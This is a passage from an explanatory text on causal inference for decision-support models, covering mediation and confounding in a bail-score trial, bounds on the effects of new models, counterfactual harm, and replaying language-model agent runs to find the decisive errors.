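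A path-specific effect extends this to graphs with more routes. The analyst lets the score act along chosen arrows and gives every other arrow the value it would have carried without the score. Grimon and Mills claim such an effect when they say that the score reduced injuries through workers' attention to the new allegation. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the score reduced injuries, because nobody randomised attention.

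### What randomising the score leaves open

The split into a direct effect of 3 points and an indirect effect of 2 assumes that suspension raises anxiety by 20 points. But caseworkers may suspend claims with muddled paperwork, and illness may cause both the muddled paperwork and the anxiety. If suspension adds only 10 points and illness accounts for the rest, the indirect effect is 1 point and the direct effect is 4. A trial that randomised the score would still give the correct total of 5, but the analyst couldn't work out the split from its results.

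The missing condition is that the decision and the outcome have no hidden common cause. Imai and colleagues state it as

Y(d) is independent of D, given X and T

where X is the recorded information about the case. (They can write Y(d) instead of Y(t, d) because they assume the score affects arrested people only through the judge, who rules out a direct effect by not telling them about it.) Among people with the same records and the same access to the score, the judge's decision must be as good as random with respect to how they would behave.

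Randomizing whether the judge sees the score does not randomize the judge's decision. In Dane County, the judge might hear from the defence lawyer that someone had a job, a family nearby or a long history in the area. These facts could make both a lenient decision and good behaviour more likely, and the researchers had no record of them. Comparing only people who received the same decision adds further bias, because the decision is a collider, affected by both the score and whatever else the judge knew.

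Imai and colleagues therefore recalculated their results with assumed correlations of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3 between the unrecorded influences on decisions and on behaviour. The results were largely consistent, but those for women became very uncertain at the higher correlations, which weakens the finding about gender. A stronger remedy would be to randomise the decisions too, which would be unacceptable for jail but might be possible for a follow-up call. Where an agency assigns cases to staff at random, researchers can instead use the differences between lenient and strict staff.

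### What a trial of one model says about the next

By the time a trial ends, engineers may have replaced the model. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, show how to use the old trial to bound the effect of a new model. For each kind of case, the analyst looks for a model in the trial that gave the same output as the new one would. The outcomes in those cases then limit what the new model could achieve, under these assumptions:

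- A model affects outcomes only through its output and its overall performance, which influences how far users trust it.
- For a given output, better overall performance never makes an outcome worse.
- Some neutral output, such as raising no alert, leaves users acting as if they had no model.
- Outcomes have a known minimum and maximum.

If no model in the trial gave the new model's output for some kind of patient, there is no overlap for those patients, and the analyst has to allow for any outcome from the minimum possible to the maximum.

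Chen and Oberst simulate a trial of two models that alert doctors when a patient is likely to fall ill. The patients belong to four equally common types, and the first type is the most likely to fall ill. An alert raises the survival rate by at least 50 percentage points for the other three types but by only slightly more than 10 for the first, perhaps because doctors are already watching those patients. The bounds below are calculated from the simulation's survival rates and ignore sampling error.

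| Model | Alerts for types | Accuracy | True survival | Bounds on survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the trial | 2 | 42.5% | 43.6% | |
| In the trial | 3 and 4 | 37.5% | 56.9% | |
| New | 2, 3 and 4 | 47.5% | 71.1% | 70.4% to 82.5% |
| New | 1 and 2 | 62.5% | 48.1% | 36.1% to 62.5% |

The most accurate model is a poor choice because half of its alerts are for patients who gain little from them. If the assumptions hold, the hospital could adopt the other new model without another trial, because even its worst case is better than both models in the trial. The bounds for the most accurate model are wide because nobody in the trial received an alert about a type 1 patient.

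A trial with two or more models can also expose false assumptions, such as the assumption that better model performance never makes outcomes worse. That assumption is false if patients do worse under the better-performing model in cases where both models gave the same output. Passing this check does not prove the assumption, since a future model might still violate it. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend trying several models at once, which also covers more combinations of patient and output.

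The assumption about performance is doubtful when outputs can be wrong, because doctors who trust a model more will also follow its mistakes more often. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) instead assume that greater trust helps when a prediction is correct and hurts when it is wrong. They measure performance separately for different kinds of people, since users learn where a model is reliable. They also assume counterfactual correctness, meaning that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome for a person than an incorrect one would have. Outcomes under a wrong prediction in the old trial are then a lower bound on outcomes under a new model that gets the same cases right, even if no earlier model gave that output.

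They tested the method on simulated decisions built from the Dane County records, with an outcome scored from 0 to 1 that rewarded court appearances and penalised bail. In one test, the model in the trial raised alerts about 28% of people and the new model about 80%. The method's bounds ran from 0.430 to 0.761 and contained the true value of 0.726. They were 0.331 wide, compared with 0.704 for the earlier method. For a retrained model, the bounds were 0.121 wide, compared with 0.362 for the earlier method.

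This extra precision requires a correct answer for every case, and the prediction must not change that answer. A later diagnosis can often provide one. A readmission score doesn't meet this requirement if it prompts nurses to make calls that prevent the readmissions it predicts. In bail cases, the correct answer is whether someone would miss court if released without bail, and courts see this only for people they release that way. In the main tests, the simulation supplied this answer for everyone. Counterfactual correctness also fails if users tend to do the opposite of what a model suggests.

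### Who was harmed?

Suppose a large randomised trial finds bad outcomes in 10% of people with a model and 8% of people without it. Under Kallus's bounds, the model harmed between 2% and 10% of people.

To see where these limits come from, let h be the share of people harmed, who have a bad outcome only with the model. Let s be the share saved, who have one only without it, and b the share who have one either way. The trial shows that

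b + h = 10% and b + s = 8%

Since s can't be negative, b is at most 8%, and it is at least zero. As h = 10% − b, h lies between 2% and 10%. These are the extremes:

| | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outcome either way | 8% | 0% |
| Harmed by the model | 2% | 10% |
| Saved by the model | 0% | 8% |
| Good outcome either way | 90% | 82% |

Both columns produce exactly the same trial results, so even a trial with a million participants couldn't tell them apart.

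The range is even less helpful to one injured person. Among people who used the model and had a bad outcome, the share who would have been fine without it is h/10%, or anywhere from 20% to 100%. A court couldn't tell from this trial whether the model more likely than not caused the injury. Splitting people by recorded characteristics can narrow the range, as it did for shift workers and the ranked feed. The analyst could also assume that the model never prevents a bad outcome, which would make h exactly 2%, but the trial can't test that assumption.

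### Counterfactual harm and its critics

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this idea into a quantity that a system could be designed to minimise. They compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action, such as no treatment, and count only the losses:

harm = E[ max{0, U(default outcome) − U(actual outcome)} | what happened ]

where U is how good an outcome is for the person. In one of their examples, half of patients survive without treatment. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing to the rest, so 60% + 0.4 × 50% = 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% survive as well. A trial would rate the treatments equally. But the second kills 0.2 × 50% = 10% of patients who would have lived, while the first kills nobody. Telling them apart takes knowledge of how the treatments work, because survival rates alone don't reveal it.

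In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern object to definitions that depend on this simple comparison, because they can miss harm when a backup cause would have produced the same result. Suppose a model rejects Ana's loan application, and a loan officer would have rejected it if the model hadn't. Ana would have been no better off without the model, so the formula gives zero harm, even though the model's decision caused her rejection. Their definition instead uses a theory of actual causation, which allows some facts to be held fixed. In this case, we can hold fixed the fact that the officer never rejected Ana, then test whether the model's decision made a difference.

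They also compare the outcome with a default level of wellbeing instead of the result of a default action. This matters when the default action is a poor standard. If a hospital's usual practice is negligent, comparing a model with that practice would show no harm when the model does equally badly. The default level must also be based on something, such as law or custom, so people can still disagree morally about what it should be. In *Quantifying Harm*, they argue that adding up everyone's expected harm can give unacceptable answers. For example, a large enough number of one-minute delays could outweigh a death.

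The missing outcome remains unknown under all of these definitions. In the trial with rates of 10% and 8%, if a bad outcome counts as a loss of 1, average harm by the formula of Richens and colleagues equals h. It therefore still lies between 2% and 10%.

### Replaying an agent

Engineers can get around the problem with software by running it again with one input changed, such as the income on a rejected loan application. This partly works for language-model agents too, which carry out a task in many steps, such as searching the web, writing code and passing messages to other agents. When a run fails, an engineer can restore the state before one step, correct that step and let the agents continue.

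*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) uses this idea to define the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would turn failure into success. The researchers collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, had people mark the decisive errors, and asked language models to find them by reading the logs. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the exact step was right 14.2% of the time. These results are for models available at the time, which had to guess from the logs without replaying any steps.

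*DoVer* (2025) tests proposed explanations for a failed run by editing a message or plan and rerunning the task from there. On two sets of general-assistant tasks, this turned 18–28% of failed runs into successes. It confirmed or refuted 30–60% of the explanations and left the rest undecided. *DoVer* also reports that several different corrections could each repair the same run, in which case no single step is to blame.

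One successful replay is weak evidence that a correction helped, because language models' output is partly random. Suppose an agent restarted from step 5 succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts without a correction and in 15 of 20 with that step corrected. The correction raises the success rate by 45 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17 to 73 points. An engineer who ran only one corrected replay and saw it succeed would not know that the agent sometimes succeeds without the correction.

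A replay also has to reproduce everything the agent interacted with. Engineers can store the web pages it read, but a corrected agent may request a page that nobody stored. If the original agent emailed a customer, engineers can change the email in the replay but can't find out how the customer would have replied to the new version. They could use a language model to play the customer, but the result would then depend on how closely the simulated customer resembled the real one.
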